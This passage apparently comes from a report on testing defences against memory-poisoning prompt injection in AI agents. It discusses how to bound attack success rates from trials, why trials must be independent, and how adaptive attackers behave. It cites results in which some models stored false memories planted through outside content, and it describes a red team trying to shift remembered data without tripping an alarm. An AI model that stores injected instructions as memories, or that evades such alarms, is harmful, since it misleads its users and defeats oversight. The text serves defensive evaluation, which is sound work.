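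The trials also have to be independent. Testing the defence on one web page 300 times shows how reliably it stops that page, but gives little evidence about others. Letta's zero in MemoryDojo came from 124 runs, which would give a bound of 2.4% if they were independent. But they used only 31 series of tasks, each with four attack goals. If the four runs of a series always had the same outcome, there would effectively be 31 trials and the bound would be 9.2%. Tasks within one run are even less independent, because they share a memory.

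Each trial in the skewed-stream test simulates a whole year. At one session a week, 300 trials would take 15,600 sessions, which may cost too much. A company that can afford only 30 trials should report the bound of 9.5%.

### An attacker who adapts

The bound applies to attacks like those in the sample, but an attacker can choose a different attack. Suppose 1% of possible web pages would get past the defence. An attacker who tries 300 of them on a private copy of the agent has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use that page against the company.

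Pulipaka and colleagues strengthened the system prompt's warnings against storing memories from outside content, and Kimi-K2.6 then stored 6.2% of the false memories about conversation. After they adapted the attack to the new prompt, the model stored 64.6%. More trials with the original attack would have made the 6.2% figure more precise but would not have revealed this weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of these memories under either attack, so a defence that fails on one model may work on another.

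Adapted attacks are not always stronger than the original. With a simpler set of warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 21.0% of the false memories from the original attack and 6.6% from the adapted one. The company should therefore test both and judge the defence by the worse result.

For the adapted tests, the company can give a separate team the defence's rules and thresholds and a fixed number of attempts. In the skewed-stream test, this team would try to move the remembered late rate as far as possible without setting off the alarm, and the company would record the largest shift. The report should state how many attempts the team had. If the team finds no way through, the company knows only that this much effort was not enough, which is weaker than a bound on the success rate. The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the search settings, since any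 of these changes can reopen a route the defence had closed.
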